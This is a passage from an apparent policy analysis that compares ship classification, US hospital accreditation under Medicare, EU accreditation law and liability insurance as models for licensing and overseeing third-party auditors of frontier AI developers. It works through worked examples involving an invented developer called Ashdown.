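The *Erika*, a Maltese tanker classed by the Italian society RINA, broke up off Brittany in December 1999. On 16 January 2008 a criminal court in Paris convicted RINA of causing pollution, along with the oil company Total and two men responsible for owning and managing the ship. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld RINA's conviction on 30 March 2010, finding that it had carelessly renewed the ship's class certificate. The court also rejected RINA's claim to share Malta's immunity, finding that RINA had waived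 it by taking part in the proceedings without invoking it.

France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed RINA's criminal and civil liability on 25 September 2012. RINA was fined €375,000 and was jointly liable for about €200 million in damages. The international convention on oil pollution protects some parties other than the shipowner from claims, but the court held that RINA could not rely on that protection because it had been reckless.

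Spain was less successful against ABS, the American society that had classed the *Prestige*, a tanker that sank off the Spanish coast in November 2002. Spain sued for $1 billion, according to *Firm Wins Appeal Upholding Dismissal of Spain’s $1B Oil Spill Suit* (2012) by Hughes Hubbard & Reed, the law firm that defended ABS. Spain argued that ABS had been negligent and reckless in certifying the ship as fit to carry fuel.

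The federal trial court in New York dismissed the case twice. It first held that the oil-pollution convention prevented Spain from suing in the United States (Spigener, 2008, *Spain Precluded from Bringing Oil Spill Case in U.S. Court*). An appeal court set that decision aside in 2009. On 3 August 2010, the trial court granted ABS summary judgment, a win without a trial, because it found that in the circumstances ABS did not owe Spain a duty over its inspection of the tanker (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2010, *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al*).

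The appeal court upheld the result on 29 August 2012 for a different reason. gCaptain's *ABS Cleared in ‘Prestige’ Liability Suit* reports that the court assumed for the sake of argument that ABS owed Spain a duty. The court found too little evidence that ABS had recklessly breached that duty and so caused the wreck. Spain had pointed to a fax in which the ship's master warned ABS of structural and other problems. According to Block (2012), in a law firm's newsletter, this and Spain's other evidence could show negligence at most. The court did not decide whether a society can ever be liable to an outsider for recklessness, so the case protects certifiers less than ABS's complete victory suggests.

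The EU's highest court examined immunity directly in a case about the *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ferry that sank in the Red Sea in 2006. More than 1,000 people died, according to Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel*. The ferry sailed under Panama's flag, and RINA had classed and certified it. Survivors and victims' families sued RINA in Genoa, where it is based. RINA replied that it had acted on Panama's behalf and that its certificates were an exercise of Panama's sovereignty. But *Classification societies are commercial — OK?* (2020), a post from the shipping-law institute IISTL, points out that the ferry's owners had chosen and paid RINA.

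In *LG and Others v Rina SpA and Ente Registro Italiano Navale* (C-641/18), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 May 2020 that the Italian courts could hear the victims' claim unless RINA had been exercising public powers. Delegation by a state was not enough to show that it had. RINA could claim immunity only to the extent that it had been exercising Panama's public powers, which the court in Genoa had to check. The Court of Justice did not decide whether RINA's work had caused the sinking.

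For AI auditors, the important distinction is between checking facts against someone else's rules and exercising state power. An auditor that tests a model and reports the results to a regulator looks more like RINA than like a government. An auditor with the legal power to order a shutdown would have a better claim to immunity. However, the ruling concerns a foreign state's immunity, so an auditor sued in the country that designated it would have to rely on other rules.

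### What could work for AI

AI certifiers could use almost the same procedure as for moving a ship from one classification society to another. If Ashdown, the invented developer, left an auditor after an unfavourable finding, the old auditor would send its successor the file, including all unresolved problems. The new auditor could not issue a certificate until Ashdown had fixed them. The file would need stronger protection than a ship's, because it might describe ways to bypass Ashdown's safeguards.

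Under the rules on repairs and alterations, a society can suspend a ship's class if the owner makes a change that affects class and doesn't call a surveyor. An AI certifier could likewise suspend a certificate when a developer replaces a model or loosens a filter without telling its auditor. This would work better than copying the five-year cycle, because a developer can replace a model within weeks, while a ship's hull corrodes slowly.

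A certifier that withdraws a voluntary AI certificate should tell the regulator why, as a classification society tells the flag state why it has withdrawn a ship's class certificate. The regulator should investigate if the reason suggests a breach of the law, and otherwise leave the developer's legal approval in place.

The technical rules are much harder to copy. Classification societies developed theirs through research and long experience with many types of ship. A surveyor can compare the thickness of a plate with a number in the rules, but AI certifiers have no agreed number of attacks that a model should resist. Marine insurers have also had more than two centuries of shipwrecks to learn from, while AI insurers have only a few years of claims, with few or none from the catastrophic failures that frontier audits are meant to prevent.

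A government could imitate port inspections by testing released models itself and publishing the failures under each auditor's name. But there are far fewer frontier developers than ships. Suppose ten developers each receive four audit reports a year, and six auditors share the work equally. After three years, each auditor would have produced 20 reports, whereas Paris MoU rates a society only after at least 60 inspections. If 4% of an auditor's reports were seriously wrong, similar to the Bulgarian Register's detention rate, there would still be a 44% chance of finding no serious errors in its 20 reports. To identify a weak auditor reliably, the government would need to test many more products or plant known flaws for auditors to find.

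The small number of developers also makes the limit on dependence hard to apply. A classification society can lose one shipowner and still have thousands of ships to survey, but an AI auditor with three large clients might lose a third of its income if one left. A strict rule against depending on a single company could therefore exclude most specialist auditors. Regulators could start by requiring auditors to disclose each client's share of their income, then add a cap as the market grows.

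## US hospitals: private accreditation that counts as Medicare approval

To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, an American hospital must comply with health and safety rules called conditions of participation. To show that it complies, the hospital can have a state agency inspect it or get accreditation from an approved private body. Accreditation gives the hospital "deemed status", which means that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, treats it as meeting the conditions.

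In this industry, "accreditation" means a certificate for the hospital itself rather than a finding that an auditor is competent. CMS's approval of the accreditor is equivalent to designation.

### How CMS approves an accreditor

The nine accreditors approved by CMS inspect more than 9,000 healthcare providers a year, according to a CMS fact sheet (2026). The best known is the Joint Commission, a nonprofit that accredits most US hospitals. Congress named it in the original Medicare law of 1965, and its hospital programme did not need CMS's approval until a 2008 law required it.

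CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a final rule published in June, describes how CMS approves accreditors. An accreditor submits its standards, inspection methods, staff training, conflict-of-interest policies and finances. CMS checks that the standards meet or exceed Medicare's and that the inspections are comparable to those by state agencies. The public has 30 days to comment, and CMS must decide within 210 days of receiving a complete application. Approval lasts up to six years.

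A hospital accreditor makes its own decision, which CMS accepts in place of a state inspection. It does not act as the government's agent, as a ship classification society does when working for a flag state.

### One survey, two sets of standards

Accreditors can set stricter standards than Medicare's, as CMS (2026) confirms in a memo to state agencies. One team can check both sets of standards on the same visit, and visits must happen at least every three years. The final rule will make the two sets easier to tell apart by requiring accreditors to include the wording of the Medicare conditions in their own standards and to give CMS a crosswalk between the two.

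Suppose Medicare requires a hospital to run an infection-control programme, and the hospital's accreditor also sets a target that staff clean their hands on at least 90% of the occasions when they should. The accreditor's surveyors read the programme's records and watch 200 of these occasions. Staff clean their hands on 160 of them, or 80%, so the hospital meets the Medicare condition but misses the accreditor's target.

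If the accreditor withdrew Alder's accreditation for this, Alder would lose its deemed status but not necessarily its place in Medicare. The state agency would take over the inspections and apply only the federal conditions. Because of this fallback, hospitals don't have to meet the accreditor's stricter standards to participate in Medicare. An AI law that accepts a private certificate as proof of compliance needs a similar fallback, or developers will have to meet whatever extra criteria the private scheme adds.

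The opposite case has caused more trouble. CMS found that some facilities kept their accreditation after Medicare had expelled them over quality and safety problems. Patients could have taken that accreditation as a sign of high standards when the facility did not meet the minimum. The final rule requires accreditors to withdraw accreditation in these cases.

### What the re-inspections found

For years CMS had state inspectors check a sample of the accreditors' work. The inspectors did their own full survey within 60 days of an accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS calls these checks look-back validation surveys.

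The inspectors looked for serious deficiencies, meaning those that substantially limit a facility's ability to provide adequate care or that harm patients' health and safety. CMS counted an accreditor's survey as a miss if the inspectors found a serious deficiency that had probably existed at the time of the survey and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable. The disparity rate is the number of misses divided by the number of re-inspections. The latest published rates are for the 2019 fiscal year.

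| Type of facility | Facilities with deemed status | Re-inspected | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 3,332 | 99 | 42% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 466 | 20 | 45% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and mostly rural) | 449 | 13 | 46% |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 1,803 | 67 | 34% |
| Hospices | 2,458 | 32 | 19% |
| Home health agencies | 4,034 | 84 | 8% |

The 42% for hospitals is the share of surveys in which the accreditor missed at least one serious deficiency, not the share of serious deficiencies that accreditors missed. If a survey covers 22 conditions and the accreditor has a 2.4% chance of missing a serious deficiency under each one, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.976²², or about 41%.

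The disparity rate can also make accreditors look better than they are. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined an earlier sample in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). State inspectors had re-inspected 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and found serious deficiencies in 157. The Joint Commission had identified no serious deficiencies in 123 of those 157. By CMS's formula the disparity rate would be 123 ÷ 500, or about 25%, but the Joint Commission had missed 78% of the deficient hospitals. The 25% is the likelihood that an accredited hospital has a serious problem its accreditor missed, while the 78% is a better measure of how well the accreditor finds problems.

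The samples are small. With 99 re-inspections, the margin of error on the hospital rate is about 10 percentage points, so the fall from 47% the year before could easily be due to chance. For critical access hospitals, one different result would move the rate by 8 percentage points.

The method also assumes that the state inspectors are right. It does not count deficiencies that the accreditor found and the state missed, and nobody sent a second state team to see how often two teams with the same training disagree. Ordinary disagreement between inspectors probably explains some of the 42%, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

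### From re-inspection to observation

CMS suspended the look-back surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the final rule abolishes them. Most commenters on this part of the rule wanted CMS to phase out or drop the surveys. They argued that two full inspections within 60 days burdened hospitals, and that a hospital could change between visits.

Under the new method, government observers accompany the accreditor's team and record whether it examines each Medicare condition properly. If the team is supposed to examine 100 conditions across several surveys and the observers see it examine 75, its "process disparity rate" is 25%. The American Hospital Association had supported direct observation (AHA 2024).

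Watching surveys can show why accreditors miss problems. In a pilot of 30 surveys in 2018 and 2019, observers found that some teams kept to strict time limits even when a problem needed more investigation. Some favoured yes-or-no checks over deeper enquiry, and some skipped off-site locations. Some may also have accepted the staff's word without looking at records.

But a team could examine all 100 conditions, overlook a serious deficiency and still have a perfect score. Inspectors may also work more carefully when someone is watching. CMS says accreditors did not seem to send their best teams to the pilot surveys, since the same surveyors seldom appeared twice, but ordinary teams may still have taken extra care. CMS is giving up re-inspections, its only regular measure of what accreditors miss, and would have done better to keep a small number of them alongside the observers.

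### Whether accredited hospitals have better outcomes

The best-known comparison of patient outcomes is *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2018). It compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected, using the records of about 4.2 million Medicare patients aged 65 and over.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
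|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths from medical conditions was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The difference in readmissions was significant but small. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better on deaths or readmissions than those with other accreditors.

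The study's results suggest that private accreditors protect patients about as well as state agencies do, and they provide little support for paying more for the higher tier. If the accreditors' extra standards made a large difference to patients, it would probably have appeared in a sample this big. However, the study cannot prove what effect accreditation has, because hospitals choose whether to seek it and the two groups differ in size and location. It also cannot show whether inspection works, because both groups were inspected.

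Other studies are more favourable. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared hospitals on 16 measures of whether patients received recommended treatment. On 13 of these, hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission were more likely to score above 90% in 2008. However, they had also tended to score higher in 2004, and most of the study's authors worked for the Joint Commission. A hospital can also improve these scores without saving many lives.

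*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes worldwide. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five reported none, and no study found that accreditation did harm overall. But the comparisons that linked accreditation to lower mortality covered only the Joint Commission and a Danish programme. Some compared accredited hospitals that complied closely with the standards to others that complied less. Well-run hospitals are likely to have both better compliance and fewer deaths, even if accreditation has no effect.

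*Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compares 24 outcomes at 1,043 large hospitals accredited by either the Joint Commission or DNV, which is part of the same group as the ship classification society. The comparison can help a hospital choose between accreditors, but it cannot show whether accreditation is worthwhile because it has no state-inspected group. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of 24 separate tests would show a difference by chance alone.

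### Accreditors that sell consulting

Some accreditors sell consulting to the same hospitals they inspect. One common service is the mock survey, a practice inspection after which consultants list the faults a real one might find. Selling consulting gives the accreditor a reason to overlook a client's faults, so that its advice appears to have worked, or to exaggerate them and sell more advice.

CMS began investigating after a 2017 *Wall Street Journal* article. In 2018 it asked for public comments and received 128. About half came from commenters who saw no conflict of interest, mostly accreditors and facilities that used the services.

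The accreditors' main defence is that firewalls stop their consulting and inspection divisions from sharing information. One accreditor told CMS that GAO had reviewed its firewall policies and found no concerns. Another commenter argued that surveyors cannot favour a client if they do not know what the consultants worked on. CMS replied that the conflict of interest may affect the final accreditation decision rather than the details of the survey.

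This is a reasonable answer, but CMS argues mainly from incentives, and neither that argument nor a review of firewall policies can settle the question. CMS could have compared disparity rates between hospitals that bought consulting from their accreditor and those that did not. Abolishing the look-back surveys makes that comparison impossible in future.

CMS proposed restrictions in February 2024 and adopted a narrower version in June 2026. Accreditors will be barred from running mock surveys for a facility they accredit before its first inspection or in the 12 months before re-accreditation, according to RISE Health's *CMS tightens oversight of accrediting organizations*. Accreditors can still offer general education, and hospitals can hire independent consultants at any time.

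The 12-month gap prevents a practice inspection just before the real one. But an accreditor can sell advice during the first two years of a three-year cycle and inspect the results in the third, so it still judges its own work and risks losing a paying client. California's AB 1405 is stricter because it bars AI auditors from evaluating their own work. A Medicaid rule that CMS cites is also stricter, because it bars an outside reviewer from assessing a managed-care company that the reviewer has accredited in the previous three years.

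Critics also found an inconsistency in the proposal. CMS argued that banning accreditors from consulting for a hospital before its first inspection would let inspectors see its normal condition, but the hospital can still pay an independent consultant to rehearse the inspection. The ban therefore reduces the accreditor's conflict of interest but does little to prevent coaching.

Some commenters said Congress had never given CMS the power to regulate accreditors' business practices. CMS disagreed but made concessions. Accreditors will not have to send it every inspection report, or their surveyors' conflict-of-interest declarations every year. CMS kept a requirement for accreditors that perform badly to submit a correction plan, which it will publish, although one commenter warned that this would expose the accreditors to lawsuits.

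The rule takes effect on 16 June 2027, according to the AHA. At least one accreditor, ACHC, is preparing to comply. It states in *CMS Final Rule on Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026) that it will extend its conflict-of-interest policies to all its programmes.

### Re-inspecting a handful of AI developers

AI schemes could copy the look-back survey, and it would suit them better than it suited hospitals. A hospital changes between inspections, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, filters and tools that the auditor tested. If Ashdown's first auditor reports that a model answered 15 of 500 dangerous requests, a government team can put the same requests to the same version two months later. The law would have to require Ashdown to keep that copy. Findings about staff or security would still go out of date, so the government team should check those first.

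CMS re-inspected about 3% of accredited hospitals. If there were only ten frontier developers, the same rate would cover less than one company, so an AI agency should sample findings instead of companies. If each developer again receives four audit reports a year, with 50 findings in each, the agency could recheck five randomly chosen findings from each report, or 200 a year across all ten developers. If each check takes one expert four days, the work needs about four full-time staff.

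Errors tend to cluster because the same team produces all the findings in a report. If errors in the same report have a correlation of 0.2, the 200 findings provide about as much information as 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.2), or 111, independent ones. If 10% of findings are wrong, the agency could estimate the error rate to within about 6 percentage points, which is precise enough to tell the public whether AI audits are generally reliable. With six auditors, the margin for each would be about 14 points after one year and 8 after three, which is too wide to rank them.

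Some changes to CMS's method would help:

- The agency should check the most safety-critical findings more often than the rest, and adjust the overall rate to allow for this.
- Auditors and developers should not know in advance which findings it will check. They will all expect a re-inspection, so only the choice of findings can be a surprise.
- It should count false alarms as well as missed problems, and have a third team repeat a few checks to measure how often its own staff are wrong.
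- Observers should accompany some of the original audits, to see whether auditors accept a developer's word without checking it.

Publishing the results is harder for frontier AI than for hospitals because there are so few companies. Federal law stops CMS from disclosing most accreditation surveys, so it reports disparity rates to Congress. An AI agency could do the same, but the error rate of an auditor with only one client would reveal how far to trust that client's audit. The agency could publish a combined rate for all auditors every year and a separate rate for each auditor every three years. If it found a serious error, it should tell the regulator immediately and publish the details once the developer had fixed the problem.

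## Who approves the auditor, and where the rules conflict

Private accreditors of American hospitals need approval from one federal agency, but an AI auditor whose work supports both a legal decision and a voluntary certificate may need approval from an accreditation body, a state agency and the owner of the voluntary scheme. These approvers test different things, and an auditor can satisfy one while breaking another's rules.

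### What each kind of approval tests

| Approval | Who grants it | What it tests | Can it cover legal and voluntary work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public accreditation (EU) | One national body per country | Competence and impartiality for a stated scope, with later monitoring | Yes, by law |
| Private accreditation (US) | Competing bodies, such as ANAB and A2LA | Usually the same international standards | Yes, if the government and the scheme owner both accept the accreditor |
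| State registration (California) | A government agency | Disclosures, but not competence in advance | It permits the work but says little about its quality |
| Government licence (FRONTIER Act) | A government agency | Independence, methods and staff | Partly, because the voluntary scheme may need other skills |
| Professional licence (accountants) | A state board or professional body | Training, experience and ethics | Yes for conduct, but not for expertise in AI |

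The EU has the clearest rule on accrediting auditors for both statutory and voluntary work. *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) applies to accreditation whether the assessment is compulsory or voluntary. EU legislators reasoned in the preamble that the quality of a certificate matters equally in both cases. A firm accredited to assess emotion-recognition systems could therefore use that accreditation to seek both designation under the AI Act and admission to a voluntary scheme.

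National accreditation bodies must be non-profit and may not sell consultancy or compete with each other. They also review each other's work. European Accreditation's *Position on the revision of Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 on accreditation* (2025) argues that competition would lead to "accreditation shopping", in which assessors choose the most lenient accreditor. The association represents 48 national bodies that benefit from having no competitors, but the risk is real, and the same risk arises when developers choose their auditors.

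Competition could bring new AI programmes to market sooner. If a national body does not yet offer the accreditation an assessor needs, EU rules let the assessor apply in another member state. European Accreditation wants the law to mention AI explicitly and to make accreditation the only way for a would-be notified body to prove its competence. The European Commission (2026) expected to propose changes to the wider product framework in the third quarter of 2026. In November the proposal was still a few weeks away, according to *Konec jedovatých hraček?* in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny.

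Accountants could sign both statutory and voluntary reports under one code of ethics, but a licence to practise accountancy does not show that someone can test a frontier model. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), published by the accountants' body ICAEW, quotes an ICAEW official as saying that ISAE 3000, an existing international assurance standard, can apply to AI, but that whether it is enough is debatable.

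Accreditation is therefore the best candidate for an approval that both schemes share. The government and the scheme owner would each test auditors only on what accreditation doesn't cover.

### Virginia's licence and the study that replaced it

Virginia considered a more detailed test of auditors. Under the February version of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), the state's information technology agency would have licensed IVOs for specific risks. For each risk, an applicant would have had to define an acceptable level, propose measurable targets and explain how it would keep checking them. If its plan was adequate for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons, its licence would have covered only cyberattacks, so a buyer could have learned much more from it than from a general licence.

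The rules on revocation were less sensible. The agency had to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified caused material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, although the agency could first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem. Suppose an IVO verifies 50 models, each with a 1% chance a year of causing such harm. Even if the IVO has estimated every risk correctly, the chance of at least one harmful incident is about 39% a year (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). A better rule would make revocation depend on whether a competent auditor should have foreseen the harm.

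The bill dealt better with changes in method. An IVO could update its tests after notifying the agency, which then had 180 days to reject the change. If the agency rejected it, the IVO had to work with the agency to decide whether models already verified needed reassessment. Other licensing schemes should copy this, because a flawed test can affect every certificate that relied on it.

None of this became law. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, told Radio IQ that he turned it into a study because a presidential executive order threatened $1.48 billion of Virginia's broadband funding (*Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026). The study bill passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), which promotes the IVO model.

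In *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), the Virginia General Assembly told the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, what other states do and what a framework for independent verification organizations would cost. If the commission favoured a framework, it also had to evaluate whether licensing was feasible and which agency could run it. Its deadline was 1 November 2026. The legislature's budget amendment, *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000 for the work, less than a tenth of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for one limited frontier audit.

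In October, Hayes said Virginia would regulate AI in its 2027 session. He expected the session to address chatbots, children's online safety and privacy, according to Radio IQ's *Delegate* (2026). Licensing auditors may therefore have to wait. According to the same article, legislative researchers warned that the office that drafts Virginia's bills has limited expertise in technology law.

### Why the UK decided to wait

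The UK government considered accreditation for AI auditors in 2025 and postponed it. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, though third-party assessors made up a fairly small part of it. As ICAEW describes, the roadmap compared three ways of improving their quality:

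- **Certifying or registering professionals** would show clients that an assessor's staff were qualified and give those staff a career path. But few suitable courses exist, and a regulated professional body might be premature.
- **Certifying processes**, such as a method for testing a model's performance, would quickly make audits more consistent. But small firms might not be able to afford it, and the standards could soon be out of date.
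- **Accrediting organisations** through the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) would give good firms a recognised mark of competence and impartiality. But there are few relevant technical standards, and they are narrow in scope.

The government concluded that the market was too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations", according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). It chose instead to set up a consortium to develop the profession. The consortium's first-year tasks include a code of ethics and a skills framework, according to *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* by BCS, the professional body for computing. The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance tools.

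Waiting makes sense for the hardest frontier tests, because an accreditor cannot check an auditor's work against methods that experts have not agreed on. It makes less sense for management systems, since UKAS is already developing accreditation for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditors could approve auditors for one type of work at a time, starting with work that has settled standards. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, so its successor may choose differently.

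### Different standards for different parts of an audit

A shared audit combines several kinds of work, and accreditors use a different international standard for each.

| Standard | Who it covers | Example from an audit of Ashdown |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Sending the model 500 dangerous requests and counting the answers |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Judging whether the protection of the model weights is good enough |
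| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Certifying Ashdown's procedures under ISO/IEC 42001 |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products | Deciding whether to certify the model's safeguards |

Suppose a firm accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 audits Ashdown's management system and runs the 500 requests on the same visit. The count may be correct, but nobody has checked whether the firm can design such a test or repeat it reliably. A regulator that requires accredited testing could reject the result, and Ashdown would have to pay for the test again.

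The standards partly solve this problem by allowing a product certifier to use outside laboratories and inspectors, if it makes sure they meet the relevant requirements of the standards that apply to them. A firm accredited under ISO/IEC 17065 could therefore lead the shared audit, hire a specialist laboratory for the model tests and make the certification decision itself. Small laboratories could then take part without obtaining all four accreditations. Before the audit begins, the lead firm should list each planned finding, the standard it falls under and the accredited body that will produce it.

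### Accreditation that stops at the border

Proof of competence from one country may not count in another. In March 2017, the Sicilian authorities removed an Italian laboratory, Analisi G. Caracciolo, from a list of authorised laboratories because it lacked accreditation from Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body. According to Accredia, the laboratory had a certificate from Perry Johnson Laboratory Accreditation, which is based in the United States.

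The laboratory sued, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether accreditation by a foreign body could be enough if that body followed the international standards and had proved itself equivalent, for instance through a mutual recognition arrangement. On 6 May 2021 the Court said no, in *CJEU Case C-142/20 / Judgment* (2021). It also upheld the rule of one accreditation body per country against a challenge based on competition and the freedom to provide services.

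The ruling matters for AI because many of the likely auditors are American. If a US-accredited laboratory in Boston tested Ashdown's emotion-recognition tool, California could accept the accreditation, but a European authority could not treat it as the accreditation that EU law requires. The problem probably extends to voluntary certificates, since the regulation also covers voluntary accreditation. Enforcement may be uneven. The Dutch Accreditation Council's *Dutch Accreditation Counsil satisfied with European Court of Justice ruling* noted that American accreditors were also active in the Netherlands.

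A European notified body could still use the Boston laboratory's test results after examining its prompts, settings and raw outputs and repeating a sample of the tests. If the laboratory wanted regular European work, it could set up a subsidiary in a member state and have that country's national accreditation body accredit the subsidiary. Authorities in the other member states would then have to accept the accreditation, if the national body had passed its peer review.

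### When assessment turns into advice

A voluntary scheme is usually meant to help companies improve, so its auditors may have to give advice that a statutory auditor must avoid. Virginia's original bill, for example, required an IVO's plan to include procedures for "prescribing and verifying implementation of corrective actions". Suppose an IVO licensed under those terms finds that Ashdown's agents can move money without human approval, and tells Ashdown to have two managers approve every payment above $500. If Ashdown hires the same firm the next year for a compliance audit covered by California's AB 1405, the firm would have to assess a control it designed, which AB 1405 prohibits.

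Assigning different employees to the two jobs would not be enough, because the firm would still have a reason to defend its earlier advice. The IVO could avoid the problem by stating only the result Ashdown must achieve, such as "no agent can make an unauthorised payment". If a scheme requires detailed advice, a different firm should provide it.

### When an auditor loses one approval

The EU regulation requires an accreditation body to restrict, suspend or withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor is no longer competent or has seriously breached its obligations. It does not specify what a voluntary scheme should do next. An automatic link between approvals would protect buyers from a dishonest auditor, but could also end sound certificates because of an administrative mistake. The response should depend on the reason:

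| Why one approver suspends the auditor | What the other approver should do |
|---|---|
| It falsified test results | Suspend it immediately and review its past work |
| Its only expert in biological risk left | Suspend it for biological risk only |
| It sold advice to a client it audits | Suspend its work for that client and check whether it advised others |
| It paid a registration fee late | Keep its own approval, but check whether the auditor can still work legally |
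| It broke a voluntary scheme's rules on using the logo | Take no action unless the misuse misled people about legal compliance |

This works only if the approvers tell each other why they acted. Ashdown should therefore hire auditors whose contracts let the accreditation body, the government agency and the scheme owner share those reasons. Ashdown also needs to know what happens to reports the auditor has already signed. A competent test from March is still good evidence if the auditor lost its biological-risk expert in June, but someone should recheck it if the auditor falsified results that month.

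### Why paying the auditor is a problem

Even a well-qualified auditor may be lenient if the company it audits can replace it. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil argues that this is the central flaw in the IVO model. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities could look for a credit-rating agency that would approve them, so agencies competed by being lenient. Weil expects AI developers to choose among IVOs in the same way. He wrongly says that SB 813 failed, but his argument still applies to California, where developers will choose their IVOs unless the legislature adopts the governor's November proposals.

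Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from Ashdown and expects to keep the contract for five years, earning $1 million in total. If an unfavourable report would raise the chance of losing Ashdown by 40 percentage points, issuing one costs the auditor $400,000 on average. If the government discovers only 5% of falsely favourable reports, the penalty would have to exceed $8 million to outweigh that cost.

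If the auditor in a shared audit also earns $200,000 a year from Ashdown's voluntary certificate and would lose both contracts together, the penalty needed to deter dishonesty doubles to $16 million. Re-inspections that raised the chance of discovery to 25% would reduce it to $3.2 million. Some auditors would be honest regardless, but a regulator should not design a system that depends on their honesty.

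The usual answer to lenient auditors is for the government to revoke their licences. Weil replies that this requires a public body expert enough to second-guess the auditors' technical judgements, and if governments had that expertise, they would have much less reason to rely on private auditors. This slightly overstates the problem, because rechecking a sample of findings takes far fewer experts than auditing every developer, though the government would still need some of its own.

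### Making insurers responsible

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. The insurer would assess the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and could make continued cover conditional on safety improvements. An insurer that was too lenient would lose money on claims. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a new assessment.

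The main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies electrical and other products. It began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment was likely to cause fires. Manufacturers now pay UL directly. Weil answers this apparent counterexample by arguing that the person injured by a faulty toaster is usually its buyer, so customers want strict tests. A customer who uses an AI agent may not care as much about a cyberattack on somebody else.

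Insurance would help most with losses that are fairly likely and small enough for an insurer to pay. It would help much less with catastrophes. Suppose Ashdown has $1 billion of cover and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $100,000. A $1 million precaution that halved the risk would be worth $10 million to society but only $50,000 to the insurer, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it.

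Weil accepts this limit and suggests several additions. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. The government would keep overseeing the most extreme risks. Developers could share the cost of any catastrophe one of them caused, as nuclear operators do in the United States, and courts could award punitive damages for near misses. Weil also argues that many precautions, such as securing model weights, reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses. That is true of security, but testing whether a model can help design a biological weapon would probably prevent few ordinary claims.

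A more immediate objection is that insurers may not know enough to do the job. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the customers' safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a system for verifying such controls. A post by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that early cyber insurers mostly covered data breaches because state laws required companies to report them, while many other attacks stayed secret.

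Weil points out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had a record of losses, and that they can charge more when the evidence is poor. But a high premium does not make a developer safer unless the insurer knows which improvements would justify lowering it. Insurance would therefore work better alongside mandatory audits and incident reports than in place of them. The insurer could then choose the auditor, and one inspection could supply evidence for the legal report, the voluntary certificate and the premium.

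### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and an overseer

Governments could also weaken the link between developer and auditor without involving insurers, by having an agency assign auditors, as California is considering. But random assignment could prevent a shared audit. If only four of six licensed auditors also had approval from Ashdown's voluntary scheme, Ashdown would have a one-in-three chance of needing a second audit. The agency could avoid this by choosing at random among those four. If only one auditor had both approvals, though, Ashdown could select it by choosing that voluntary scheme, so the agency should set a minimum number of candidates.

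Pooling fees would stop developers from paying auditors directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them among companies. For a shared audit, the fee for the voluntary certificate should also go through the fund. Otherwise, Ashdown could still reward a lenient auditor with the voluntary work, which is the more profitable part.

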